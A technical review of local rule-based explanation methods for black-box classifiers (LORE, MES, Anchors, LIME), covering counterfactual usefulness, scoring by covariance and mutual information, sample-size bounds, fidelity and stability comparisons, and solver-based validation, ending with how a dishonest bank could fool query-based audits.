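Even a correct counterfactual rule may be useless to the person who receives it. Guidotti and colleagues give an example from the compas data, in which a defendant is labeled "high risk" under a rule that he is at most 39 years old, African-American and a recidivist. The two counterfactuals are being over 40 and being "Native American". He cannot change his race and can only wait to get older.

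Other changes are possible but difficult. In an example from the German credit data, LORE finds two ways to reverse the output. The applicant can reduce the loan amount to 836 or less, or change the credit history from "critical account" to "all paid back". Each counts as one failed condition, although the applicant can make the first change on the spot and the second could take years.

Guidotti and colleagues suggest adding knowledge about the features to the count of failed conditions. They point out that for someone aged 26, the condition "age ≤ 25" looks closer than "age > 30", but only the second can come true. LORE_sa's list of features that must not change is a cruder version of this idea, because putting age on the list also discards rules that would only require waiting. The program should apply this filter before the count. If it first chose the rules with the fewest failed conditions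 and then removed those involving age or race, the defendant in the compas example would get no counterfactual, even if the tree contained a path with two changes that he could make.

Another reply is that a counterfactual can be useful without being advice. Guidotti and colleagues propose using LORE's explanations to look for bias, and the counterfactual about race is the most important part of the output for that purpose. It is better evidence than the condition on race in the rule, which could be superfluous. When race is the only condition that fails, changing race alone reverses the tree's output. An auditor can then change only the race in the defendant's record and query the black box to check whether its output changes too. Filtering out such counterfactuals makes sense in a letter to an applicant, but it would hide this evidence from an auditor.

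*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviews counterfactual methods that work on any classifier and concludes that the major ones find spurious correlations instead of causes, which can lead to wrong or biased explanations. This broader objection is only partly fair to LORE. When LORE changes an input and queries the black box again, any difference in the output is an effect of the change. But LORE usually changes several features at once and relies on the tree to identify which of them mattered. If two features vary together among the neighbours, the tree may split on the wrong one.

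The objection is stronger when applied to the applicant's life than to the classifier. LORE changes one feature and holds the others fixed, which people often cannot do. Suppose the 22-year-old clerk follows the advice to earn more than 900, but takes four years to get from 800 to 1,000. She is then 26, and the tree denies her again because clerks over 25 must earn more than 1,500. The counterfactual rule includes the age limit, but the changed case, a 22-year-old clerk with a slightly higher income, does not show it.

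## MES: choosing a rule by its statistical link to the prediction

Turner's Model Explanation System (MES) takes a fixed list of simple yes/no statements, such as "the customer spent at least $500 abroad today", and scores each one in advance on a large sample of ordinary inputs. When the classifier flags a case, MES reports the highest-scoring statement that is true of that case. Anchors and LORE instead start with the instance and query the classifier on altered versions of it.

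A statement's score is therefore the same for every customer. Two customers can get different explanations only if some statement is true of one and false of the other.

Someone has to write the list of statements, and choosing what to include is the only control over how simple the explanations are. Turner treats a statement as either simple enough to be on the list or not. MES doesn't favor short statements over long ones on the list, so it has no equivalent of the minimality that the logical methods require.

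### The score

Call the flagged output an alert, and write f = 1 for an alert and f = 0 for any other output. E stands for a statement, with E(z) = 1 if it is true of case z. To explain an alert for instance x, MES considers the statements with E(x) = 1 and picks the one with the highest value of

S(E) = P(E | f = 1) − P(E | f = 0)

The first term is the share of alerts for which the statement is true, and the second is the same share among all other cases. (S is a score here, not a set of features as in the logical methods.)

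Suppose a card company's classifier checks 1,000 customers in a day and raises alerts for 100 of them. Of those 100, 80 spent at least $500 abroad, and so did 90 of the other 900. The statement "the customer spent at least $500 abroad" has a score of 80/100 − 90/900 = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

A statement that is true exactly when the classifier raises an alert scores 1. The list always includes a "null explanation", which is true of every case and scores 1 − 1 = 0, so MES never has to report a statement with a negative score.

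To explain a non-alert, MES swaps the two terms, which reverses the sign of every score. A statement that explains some alerts therefore cannot explain a non-alert, because its score would be below that of the null explanation. The same customer can still match statements of both kinds. For example, she may have spent $500 abroad, which is typical of alerts, and bought nothing from new merchants, which is typical of non-alerts.

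Turner notes that S is proportional to the covariance between the statement and the classifier's output. For two yes/no variables, the covariance is the probability that both equal 1, minus the product of their separate probabilities. With p = P(f = 1),

Cov[E, f] = P(E and f = 1) − P(E) · p

Here P(E and f = 1) = p · P(E | f = 1), and P(E) = p · P(E | f = 1) + (1 − p) · P(E | f = 0). Substituting both gives

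Cov[E, f] = p(1 − p) · P(E | f = 1) − p(1 − p) · P(E | f = 0) = P(f = 1) · P(f = 0) · S(E)

In the example, the covariance is 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.70 = 0.063. The direct calculation, 80/1,000 − 0.17 · 0.1, also gives 0.063. The factor P(f = 1) · P(f = 0) is the same for every statement, so S and the covariance give the same ranking.

### Looking up a threshold

In the basic version of MES, every statement compares one number with a threshold. The number can be a feature, such as spending abroad, or a predefined function of several features. The algorithm has five steps.

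1. Draw inputs from the distribution of cases and query the classifier, until there are n alerts and n non-alerts.
2. For each feature, calculate the cumulative distribution in each group, which is the share of the group with values up to a, for every a.
3. Subtract one distribution from the other. The difference at a is the score of the statement "the feature is at most a".
4. For every possible value of the feature, store the best threshold among the statements that are true of that value.
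5. When an alert comes in, look up the stored threshold for its value on each feature, and report the one with the highest score.

The first four steps happen only once. Repeating them with each feature's sign reversed covers statements of the form "at least a".

The table shows some thresholds for spending abroad in the invented example.

| Statement | True of alerts (of 100) | True of others (of 900) | S |
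|---|---|---|---|
| at least $100 | 95 | 360 | 0.55 |
| at least $500 | 80 | 90 | 0.70 |
| at least $1,000 | 65 | 27 | 0.62 |
| at least $1,700 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

All four statements are true of a customer who spent $2,000, so MES stores the $500 threshold for her. Only the first is true of a customer who spent $300, so MES gives him "at least $100" unless another feature scores better.

Turner illustrates the same effect with a classifier that has two features. MES explains one instance by saying that its second feature is at most 0.5, and another by saying that it is at most 0.25. The tighter threshold must have the better score, since MES chose it for an instance that satisfies both. The first instance gets 0.5 because its value is above 0.25. Turner's figure also shows the explanations disagreeing with the classifier at the edges of the plot. This hardly affects the scores because few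 inputs fall there, whereas in the logical methods a single such disagreement would disqualify a rule.

### How many samples the search needs

The shares in the table are exact for those 1,000 customers, but MES has to estimate them for all the inputs the classifier might receive. According to Turner, his 2015 paper proved that the chosen statement's score is within ε of the best available, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

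n = ⌈8 ln(4M/δ) / ε²⌉

M is the number of functions that the algorithm compares with thresholds, and the brackets mean rounding up. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality leads to the same formula. It gives an upper bound of 2e^(−2nη²) on the probability that a cumulative distribution estimated from n draws is wrong by more than η at any point.

1. There are M functions and two groups, so the algorithm estimates 2M distributions. The probability that any of them is wrong by more than η is at most 4M · e^(−2nη²). Setting this equal to δ gives n = ln(4M/δ) / (2η²).
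2. S is the difference between two distributions, so it is wrong by at most 2η.
3. The algorithm may overrate the statement it picks by 2η and underrate the best one by 2η, so it can lose at most 4η. Setting ε = 4η gives Turner's formula.

In his experiment with photographs of faces, Turner describes each face with 150 numbers. Each number can have an upper or a lower threshold, so M = 300. With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.05, 4M/δ is 24,000, whose natural logarithm is 10.0858. Multiplying this by 8 and dividing by ε² (0.000625) gives 129,098.4, which rounds up to the 129,099 samples that Turner reports.

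The number of queries is larger than n, because the algorithm needs n cases of each output. If the classifier raises alerts for 10% of inputs, collecting 129,099 alerts takes about 1.29 million queries. If it raises alerts for one input in 1,000, as a fraud detector might, collecting the same number takes about 129 million.

After that, an explanation requires no queries. The 2018 version of LORE uses 10,000 queries per explanation, so it would reach 1.29 million after about 129 explanations. MES therefore needs fewer queries for a bank that explains hundreds of alerts a day. A single refused applicant could not use MES, because it needs too many queries and requires knowing how the features of all the bank's customers are distributed.

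### Four explanations for a credit model

Turner tested this basic version with a logistic regression on the German credit data. The logistic regression had predicted better than the alternatives he tried, including support vector machines and decision trees. MES produced only four different explanations for the test cases.

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| no checking account | 0.491 |
| past payment delays or worse | 0.275 |
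| already has other loans | 0.256 |
| loan duration under 22 months | 0.244 |

The first three use checking account status and credit history, which together account for 99% of the explanations. Loan duration accounts for the remaining 1%.

Because every statement has the same score for everyone, the four work like an ordered list, and each applicant gets the first statement that is true of them. An applicant without a checking account always gets the first explanation, whatever else is in the application. This makes the explanations consistent and easy to learn, but a reader learns little from them about how applicants without a checking account differ from one another.

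The lower scores are also weak. A statement could score 0.244 if it were true of 60% of the cases with the output in question and 35.6% of the others.

The order of the last three statements is also uncertain. Turner drew his samples from the training data, and the whole dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so 129,099 draws repeat the same few hundred people many times. The limit of 0.025 therefore applies to the error in describing those people, not future applicants. A share near one half, estimated from 400 real people, has a standard error of 0.025, which is larger than the gap between 0.275 and 0.256.

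Turner could not explain why the model would treat shorter loans as riskier. The labels may be reversed. The public dataset codes good risks as 1 and bad risks as 2, and nearly nine in ten of its applicants without a checking account are good risks. If f = 1 meant a good risk in Turner's test, the first and fourth statements would both make sense as reasons for approval.

### Rules with two conditions

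All four explanations have a single condition, although Turner's paper opens with a rule that has two. In that example, an analyst learns that a customer made two in-person transactions in the USA and then spent $1,700 in another country. MES would express this as

(xᵢ ≥ 2) ∧ (xⱼ ≥ 1700)

where xᵢ is the number of transactions, xⱼ is the amount spent abroad, and ∧ means "and". The credit test never searched for such rules, so it provides no evidence about how well MES finds them.

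The general definition allows rules that combine conditions. For example, the function max(2 − xᵢ, 1700 − xⱼ) is at most zero exactly when xᵢ ≥ 2 and xⱼ ≥ 1700, so someone could add it to the list of candidates. But MES does not build rules from smaller parts as Anchors does, so they would have to list every combination beforehand.

Suppose each of the 48 features in the credit data had ten possible thresholds in each direction. That would give 960 conditions and about 460,000 pairs of conditions. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of M, so n would rise to about 223,000, less than twice Turner's figure. But the number of functions to score would be over 1,500 times the 300 in the face experiment. For rules with three or more conditions, scoring every function soon becomes impractical.

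### Weighted sums and the face of Colin Powell

Turner's 2016 extension searches a different kind of larger space, made up of statements that a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. These statements can't all be listed because there are infinitely many possible weights.

The extension treats the search as a classification problem. A statement E that tries to predict the classifier's output can make two kinds of mistake, and the average of its two error rates is

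½ · [P(E = 0 | f = 1) + P(E = 1 | f = 0)] = ½ · (1 − S(E))

The statement about spending $500 abroad misses 20% of the alerts and wrongly covers 10% of the other cases, so its average error is 15%. This equals ½ · (1 − S), with S = 0.70, so maximising S is the same as minimising the average error. Minimising it directly is hard because it jumps whenever the boundary crosses a case. Turner replaces it with the smooth or piecewise linear penalties that standard programs for logistic regression and support vector machines minimise.

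1. Pick a random case x from the set of cases to explain.
2. Make a training sample. More than half of it consists of copies of x, labelled as alerts. The rest is half alerts and half non-alerts, drawn from the distribution of inputs.
3. Fit a linear classifier to this sample and store its weights.
4. Remove from the set every case that the linear classifier gets right, and repeat until no cases are left.
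5. Run the basic version of MES with the stored weighted sums as its list.

The copies of x are included because an explanation must be true of its instance. Turner calls them a "poor man's" substitute for imposing that condition exactly. The last step imposes it exactly and restores the guarantee about ε. But the guarantee covers only the stored sums, so better weights may exist that the fitting did not find.

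Turner applied the extension to a support vector machine trained on 966 photographs of 50 × 37 pixels to recognise seven political figures. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduced each photograph's 1,850 pixel values to the 150 numbers mentioned above. To explain why the classifier labelled a photograph as Colin Powell, Turner defined f = 1 as "the output is Powell" and f = 0 as "the output is one of the other six names".

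Turner converts the 150 weights, which would be hard to interpret as a list, back into an image the size of the photograph. He subtracts the average face from the photograph and multiplies the result by the weight image, pixel by pixel. The product is positive and supports the label "Powell" where both images are brighter than average or both are darker, and it counts against the label where one is brighter and the other darker. The explanation, which has a score of 0.865, is that the products have a net balance of 1.6%, above a threshold of 0.5%.

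According to the resulting picture, the classifier relied on dark shading on the left side of Powell's chin and below his left eye, and on dark pixels around his nostrils and smile lines. Turner points out that the light comes from Powell's right in many of the training photographs, so the classifier may have learned partly how photographers lit him. A developer would want to know this before using the classifier on new pictures. The 2015 version, which could use only one of the 150 components at a time, explained why the same classifier mistook Hugo Chavez for George W. Bush.

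Turner also subtracts enough of the explanation image from the photograph to make the statement false. He shows the altered face but does not report whether the support vector machine still labels it Powell. That query would have tested whether the pattern affects the output.

The score of 0.865 means that the statement is true of at least 86.5% of the sampled faces labelled Powell and at most 13.5% of the others. It does not determine the statement's precision, which could be anywhere from 55% to 100% if one sampled face in seven was labelled Powell.

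### Mutual information as an alternative score

MES scores rules by S, not by mutual information, another measure of the link between a rule and a prediction that is easily confused with S. In the 2016 paper, Turner selects statements by S alone and credits the 2015 paper with the proof about the sample size. That proof concerns S, so the first version of MES evidently used S too. The 2015 paper also set out axioms for a sensible explanation system, and Turner presents S as one score that fits them and is convenient to compute. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues describes MES as a scoring system derived from formal requirements, without mentioning mutual information.

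Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing whether a statement is true reduces uncertainty about the output. Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, use it to select rules for a whole model and calculate it from a two-by-two table of counts. For the statement about spending $500 abroad, the table is

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
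|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| False | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If n is the count in a cell, r its row total, c its column total and N the number of cases, then

mutual information = sum over the four cells of (n/N) · log₂(n · N / (r · c))

The quantity r · c / N is the expected count if the statement and the output were unrelated. In the top left cell, this is 170 · 100 / 1,000 = 17, far below the actual 80. A cell with the expected count adds nothing to the sum, and neither does an empty cell. Here the four terms sum to 0.1788 − 0.0689 − 0.0411 + 0.0946 = 0.163 bits.

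### Which rule each score picks

Call "at least $500 abroad" rule A and "at least $1,700 abroad" rule B. The table compares them with the other two thresholds.

| Statement | S | Mutual information (bits) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least $100 | 0.55 | 0.092 | 21% |
| at least $500 (rule A) | 0.70 | 0.163 | 47% |
| at least $1,000 | 0.62 | 0.175 | 71% |
| at least $1,700 (rule B) | 0.50 | 0.186 | 100% |

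S picks rule A, and mutual information picks rule B. Anchors would also pick rule B, the only one of the four rules to reach its 95% precision threshold.

S is higher for rule A because S compares shares of two groups of very different sizes, so it takes nine additional false matches to cancel out one additional alert. Lowering the threshold from $1,700 to $500 adds 30 alerts, which is 30% of all alerts, and 90 other customers, which is only 10% of the others.

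Mutual information favours rule B because a rule with no exceptions removes all doubt about the cases it covers. Without either rule, an analyst's uncertainty about whether a customer has an alert is 0.469 bits. That uncertainty falls to zero for the 50 customers rule B covers, but rises to 0.998 bits for the 170 customers rule A covers, because their chance of an alert is close to even. Rule A is informative overall only because few of the customers it does not cover have alerts (20 of 830).

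The better choice depends on what the analyst wants. For the customer who spent $2,000, rule B gives a sufficient condition, since everyone among the 1,000 cases who spent that much got an alert. Rule A describes what most alerts have in common, which may be more useful to someone learning how the classifier behaves. But it doesn't explain why this customer got an alert when 90 others with the same property did not.

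The problem gets worse when alerts are rare. If a statement is true of 80% of alerts and 10% of other cases, S is 0.70 however many alerts there are. But if only one customer in 1,000 triggers an alert, the statement's precision is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or 0.8%. In fraud detection, the use Turner had in mind, a high score therefore gives very little assurance that the rule is sufficient.

MES could switch to mutual information with little change. The two cumulative distributions and the overall rate of alerts determine all four cells of the table, so MES could calculate it at every threshold from the samples it already has, though the proof about the sample size would need changing. But mutual information does not guarantee sufficiency either. A rule that covers 90 alerts and 90 other customers is wrong about half the cases it covers, yet its mutual information is 0.211 bits, which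 is higher than that of rule B, which is never wrong. Only a direct requirement on precision would prevent such choices.

### Rules that point the wrong way

Unlike S, mutual information can be high for a rule that is reliably wrong, because knowing whether such a rule applies still helps an analyst predict the output. For example, a rule for alerts that covers 800 customers, none of whom has an alert, has a precision of zero, but its mutual information is 0.269 bits, higher than that of rule A or rule B.

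MES accepts only statements that are true of the instance, so it would reject this rule for all 100 alerts. That requirement is a weak safeguard, because the rule would meet it if it also covered the one alert that needs explaining. Its mutual information would still be 0.259 bits, although it would be wrong about 800 of the 801 customers it covers. Its S would be −0.88, so the null explanation would score higher.

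Verma and colleagues show the same problem in an example where the model predicts class 0 for 1,600 of 2,000 cases. They compare three rules that all predict class 0. The table adds each rule's precision and value of S.

| Class 0 cases covered (of 1,600) | Class 1 cases covered (of 400) | Precision | F1 | Mutual information (bits) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100% | 0.545 | 0.118 | 0.375 |
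| 800 | 200 | 80% | 0.615 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 71% | 0.667 | 0.118 | −0.375 |

The rule in the second row does no better than picking half the cases at random, since 80% of all cases are class 0. Mutual information and S both score it zero. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of class 0 cases covered, ranks it above the perfect rule in the first row. F1 gives its highest value to the last rule, which is less precise than a random choice.

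The counts in the last row are those that the first rule leaves uncovered. Knowing whether a case satisfies a rule is the same as knowing whether it fails the opposite rule, so the two rules must have equal mutual information with the prediction. Verma and colleagues correct for this by making the value negative whenever the count of correctly covered cases is below the expected r · c / N. This test depends on the sign of the covariance, so it always agrees with the sign of Turner's score S.

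The Learning to Explain method maximises mutual information separately for each instance, according to seminar slides from appliedAI. But it selects a subset of features rather than producing a rule, so it gives no thresholds or ranges within which the prediction should stay the same.

### When the classifier ignores the feature

Both scores measure an association between a statement and the output, which does not show that the classifier uses the feature. Suppose the fraud detector uses only the number of new merchants a customer has bought from. Travelers buy mostly from merchants that are new to them, so most alerts could still involve large amounts spent abroad. "At least $500 abroad" might then score 0.70, even though changing that amount alone would never change the output.

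MES cannot detect this from realistic data because it only compares groups of cases without altering them. Anchors and LORE are less prone to the problem because they query the classifier on cases where someone's spending changes while other features stay the same. MES can avoid the problem by sampling every feature independently. A feature that the classifier ignores is then unrelated to the output, so any statement about it scores zero, apart from sampling error.

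Turner's two experiments make this choice differently. For the faces, he drew each of the 150 components independently from a normal distribution, so the components the classifier uses are not associated with those it ignores, but the resulting faces may not resemble photographs of real people. For the credit data, he used real applicants, whose features keep their correlations. The score of 0.491 for having no checking account may therefore partly reflect other features that applicants without an account tend to share.

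## How closely the rules match the classifier

Anchors, LORE and MES infer their rules from a sample of the classifier's outputs, so the rules can be wrong about cases outside the sample. Researchers check the rules by measuring precision, coverage, fidelity and stability. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the method runs again on the same instance or a very similar one.

### Four measures that can disagree

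A tree can have high fidelity even when the applicant's own rule has low precision. Suppose LORE's tree agrees with the bank's classifier on 970 of 1,000 neighbours, a fidelity of 97%. All 30 errors could be in the leaf that the applicant reaches. If that leaf holds 80 neighbours, her rule has a precision of 50/80, or 62.5%.

Precise rules can also be unstable. In the loan example with two sufficient conditions, {guarantor} and {high income, no debt} each guarantee approval. A program that removes features in a random order will return one on some runs and the other on the rest. Both rules have a precision of 100%, but their Jaccard similarity is zero because they have no features in common.

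An explainer can easily be stable without being precise. A program that gives every refused applicant the explanation "your income is under 60,000" never changes its answer, even if the bank approves many people with such incomes. Jaccard similarity of features also ignores thresholds, so it treats "income under 20,000" and "income under 60,000" as the same explanation, although the second covers far more people and is probably wrong about many of them.

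Hit records whether the local model agrees with the black box on the instance being explained. It is the easiest measure to satisfy, since even a local model that always predicts "refuse" scores a hit for every applicant the black box refuses.

### Scores on a method's own cases

The test cases matter as much as the measure. Suppose two methods, P and Q, each generate a neighbourhood and fit a model to it, and someone then tests each model on both neighbourhoods. The fidelities below are invented.

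| | On P's neighbours | On Q's neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| P's model | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Q's model | 0.85 | 0.88 |

When each method is tested on the neighbours it generated, P's fidelity is 0.98 and Q's is 0.88. On Q's neighbours, P's fidelity is only 0.75. P scores higher in the first comparison partly because the classifier is easy to imitate on the cases P generated. It would be fairer to test both methods on real cases near the instance, which neither method generated.

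This problem affects the 2018 comparison of LORE with LIME. Guidotti and colleagues found that LORE had higher fidelity and that LIME's results varied much more from case to case. They attribute the difference to the neighbourhoods, since LORE's cases are packed closely around the instance while LIME's can be very far apart. That is a good reason to prefer LORE's neighbourhoods for a local explanation, but it also means that LIME's linear model had to fit a wider area than LORE's tree did.

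### LORE against LIME

Hit avoids this problem because it tests both methods on the same instance. Guidotti and colleagues compared hit rates on the three datasets and three black boxes described earlier. They tried LIME with two to ten features and kept its best score, which favors LIME slightly.

| Dataset | Black box | LORE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| german | random forest | 0.925 | 0.880 |
| german | neural network | 0.980 | 1.00 |
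| german | support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.966 |
| compas | random forest | 0.941 | 0.826 |
| compas | neural network | 0.987 | 0.902 |
| compas | support vector machine | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| adult | random forest | 0.901 | 0.824 |
| adult | neural network | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| adult | support vector machine | 0.985 | 0.987 |

LORE leads in six rows and LIME in three. The unweighted averages are 0.959 for LORE and 0.920 for LIME.

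Guidotti and colleagues say that LORE's score is close to 1 even where LIME beats it. That description is too favorable for the neural network on the adult data, where LORE's tree gives a different output from the network for about one person in 12, and LIME's linear model for about one in 500. LIME's lead for the neural network on the German data matters much less, because it comes to four of the 200 test cases.

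LIME does worst on random forests in every dataset, possibly because of the shape of the boundary. A random forest's output changes in steps at particular thresholds. A tree can reproduce these steps, but LIME's linear model can only draw a straight line through them. The networks may have had smoother boundaries, which would suit LIME. If so, the better method depends on the type of black box, which an outsider often does not know.

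### LORE against Anchors

The same paper compares LORE with Anchors on precision, coverage and stability. Although LORE has no precision threshold, its rules were about as precise as those from Anchors and had higher coverage throughout.

These two results are hard to combine because Guidotti and colleagues measured precision on artificial neighbours but coverage on the real test cases. A rule can be right about nearly all the neighbours it covers and also cover many real people, yet be wrong about a large share of those people. Ribeiro and colleagues' test with simulated users is more informative because it measured both precision and coverage on real cases, but it did not include LORE.

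To test stability, Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times on the same instance and used the Jaccard coefficient to measure how much the features in the ten rules overlapped. They report that LORE was more stable for every dataset and black box. The table gives their averages for two of the three black boxes.

| Dataset | Black box | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| german | neural network | 0.69 | 0.53 |
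| german | support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| compas | neural network | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| compas | support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| adult | neural network | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| adult | support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.67 |

A value of 0.32 is very low. Two rules with two features each have a similarity of 0.33 if they share only one. An applicant who asked twice why the support vector machine refused her could therefore get two largely different answers from Anchors. One possible cause is that Anchors chooses almost at random among adequate short rules, as Lopardo and colleagues found for confident predictions about text.

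The Jaccard coefficient favors LORE in one respect, because it does not count changes of threshold. LORE's tree can set a different income threshold on every run, whereas Anchors uses fixed bands.

Two methods can also be stable and still disagree with each other. For one applicant in the German data, LORE's rule has four conditions:

- credit amount over 836
- owns a home
- no other debtors
- credit history is "critical account"

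The Anchors rule for the same applicant has two conditions, the same credit history and a loan duration of at most 18 months. The two rules use five features in total and share one, so their similarity is 0.2. Both rules could still be right, as in the example of the loan with two sufficient conditions.

### What merging the trees gained

Guidotti and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the merged tree in LORE_sa makes explanations more stable. They chose the number of trees by comparing explanations of similar cases, which is a stricter test than rerunning a method on one case. Two applicants who differ by one euro of income but get different rules will reasonably suspect that the rules are arbitrary, even if each rule comes out the same on every run.

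LORE_sa's gains in fidelity come from its genetic neighbourhoods, not from merging trees. Merging made the rules less precise than those of a single tree trained on the pooled neighbours, so a user who wants the same rule every time may get one with more exceptions.

### Who runs the comparisons

LORE's developers ran all of these tests, which is typical of the field. The comparisons with Anchors in the MAnchors and ReasonX papers, from 2025 and 2026, also come from people presenting a rival or improved method. The 2023 journal version of the survey by Bodria and colleagues is broader, benchmarking widely used explanation methods on several measures. But four of its six authors also worked on LORE or LORE_sa, so it is not an independent check on LORE.

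Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, report that their own method improved on earlier ones by 9.3% in descriptive accuracy, meaning how well the explanations approximate the classifier. The method uses only real cases. It groups them by the classifier's output and looks for combinations of feature values that are unusually common in one group:

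score(c) = P(c | output) / P(c)

Suppose a combination occurs in 12 of the bank's 40 refusals and in 15 of all 100 applications. Its score is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2. Multiplying the score by the overall refusal rate of 0.40 gives the precision of the corresponding rule, 0.80 (12/15). If the bank refused one applicant in 100, the same score would mean a precision of only 2%. Moradi and Samwald call the score "confidence", which in data mining normally means precision.

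*Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using Association Rules* (Motallebi Shabestari, 2020) compares LIME and Anchors with his own method, BARBE, which trains a rule-based classifier on artificial neighbours. He found that changing how densely BARBE samples the neighbourhood could make its explanations very precise but lower their recall, so that they missed more of what they should have included. A developer who tunes such a setting for a new method but leaves the other methods on their defaults can produce a lead that would disappear if all of them were tuned.

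### Searching for a counterexample

Researchers who work on exact explanations have used solvers instead of samples to test rules found by sampling. They also favour one outcome, since they want to show that exact methods are necessary, but anyone can easily check a solver's counterexample by running the classifier on it.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) uses a solver to check rules that explain boosted trees. It translates each path in each tree into a constraint of the form "if these conditions hold, this tree contributes this score". The scores for each output are added up, and the classifier predicts the output with the highest total. The solver can then check a rule in one call by looking for an input that satisfies the rule's premise but gets a different output from the one the rule gives.

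One example is a model that assigns animals to classes using one yes/no question per class. Anchors explained why it labelled a pit viper a reptile with the rule {no hair, no milk, toothed, no fins}, but an animal can satisfy this rule and get a different label. "Reptile" gets 0.0290 if the animal is venomous and −0.0445 if it is not. "Amphibian" gets −0.0547 if the animal has a tail and 0.0079 if it does not. The rule includes neither feature, so it also covers an animal with no venom and no tail. The model labels that animal an amphibian unless its other features give a third class a higher score.

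The solver can also repair a rule. It uses the deletion algorithm for exact rules but tries to remove the sampled rule's own features last. This order tends to keep them, though it does not guarantee the smallest change. For the pit viper, the repaired rule is {no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail}, which keeps two of the four original conditions. Venom is unnecessary because, with these six features fixed, the predicted class has the highest score even when that score is −0.0445.

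In the paper, the experimenters applied these checks to five datasets, using models with 50 trees per class and at most three levels of tests in each tree. They explained every distinct case with both Anchors and LIME. LIME does not produce rules, so they treated its top features as a premise.

| Dataset | Distinct cases | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME with a counterexample | Average length, Anchors | Average length, exact rule |
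|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The comparison is unfair to Anchors, which appears to do worse than LIME on four of the five datasets. LIME takes the number of features to report as an input, and the experimenters set it to the length of an exact rule for the same case. Anchors sets its own rule length, which was usually shorter. On the German data it used about a quarter as many features, which helps explain why nearly all its rules had exceptions.

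At most 1.7% of the anchors on any dataset were sufficient but longer than necessary, meaning that the solver could remove a feature from them. For LIME's lists, the figure was as high as 20.6%.

Checking a rule took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. Repairs took under half a second on four datasets and 8.3 seconds on the German data, where finding the smallest exact rule took 63 seconds. For models of this size, a bank that uses Anchors internally could therefore check every rule before sending it to an applicant.

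The high failure rates are weaker evidence against the explanations than they seem. Anchors allows one exception in 20, and a single exception anywhere is enough to fail this test. The paper itself calls it unsurprising that explanations meant for one neighbourhood fail over the whole space of inputs. Some of the counterexamples may also describe people who could not exist. The encoding gives each person only one marital status and one relationship, but the paper describes no constraint that would exclude a husband who has never married.

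### Counting the exceptions

A better test of Anchors is to ask how many exceptions a rule has. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, count them for binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1. Such a network translates exactly into a logical formula. For a rule A and the instance's output y,

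M = (number of inputs that satisfy A and get output y) / (number of inputs that satisfy A)

They trained a small network on each of three datasets, generated anchors for 300 random test cases per dataset, and compared M with the precision that Anchors reported, which averaged more than 0.99.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
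| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On the adult data, this puts the counted precision at around 0.65. An input is "near" the instance if it satisfies the rule and differs from the instance on at most half of the other features. The gap is smaller for near inputs, as expected of a local explanation, but remains large for two of the datasets. The lending data gave the best results both in this comparison and in the solver's search for counterexamples, although the two used different classifiers.

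The counts are approximate. The settings guarantee, with at least 80% probability, that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true one. M divides one count by another, so in theory it could be wrong by a factor of more than three, which would make a value of 0.65 meaningless. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on the errors other researchers observed in practice, which averaged about 4%, and say their preliminary tests gave similar results. They note that simple random sampling would have been enough for the unrestricted case, but they used the counting program because it also handles restrictions such as closeness to the instance.

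### Which inputs should count

M equals the quantity that Anchors estimates only if the perturbation distribution D makes every input equally likely, although Narodytska and colleagues present the two as the same. D does not do this for tabular data, because Anchors copies values from real people, so it rarely tests absurd combinations.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A bank approves everyone with a guarantor except retired students. The rule "if the applicant has a guarantor, then approve" leaves two yes/no features free, and the bank refuses one of their four combinations, so M is 75%. But if only one in 100 applicants with a guarantor is a retired student, the rule's precision among applicants is 99%.

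A gap of 0.34 is therefore not evidence that Anchors miscalculated. The simulated-user test supports Anchors, because the rules Anchors produced for a neural network had a precision of 95.6% on real test cases from the adult dataset. The test used a different network, but its result would be hard to reconcile with a true precision of 0.65 on real people.

The count is still useful to someone who worries about unusual cases. A precision that describes typical applicants may not hold for an applicant with a rare combination of features. The bank's customers may also change. If the bank starts to advertise to retired people who have gone back to university, the rule about guarantors will match the classifier less often, even though the classifier is the same. An auditor can use the difference between M and the reported precision to see how much the rule depends on the current mix of applicants.

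### Classifiers that treat artificial inputs differently

Moradi and Samwald criticise LIME for approximating the classifier on altered cases that may never occur in real data. The same objection applies to LORE's implausible neighbours. A classifier learns from real cases, so its training doesn't determine how it should treat cases that don't occur in real data.

A dishonest owner could exploit this. Suppose a bank wants to refuse everyone from a certain district without an auditor noticing. It combines two classifiers with a detector that guesses whether an application is real:

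f(z) = g(z) if z looks real, and h(z) if z looks artificial

Here g refuses people from the district, and h refuses people with two or more missed payments. Every real applicant gets the output of g, but a method that queries the bank with altered applications mostly gets the output of h.

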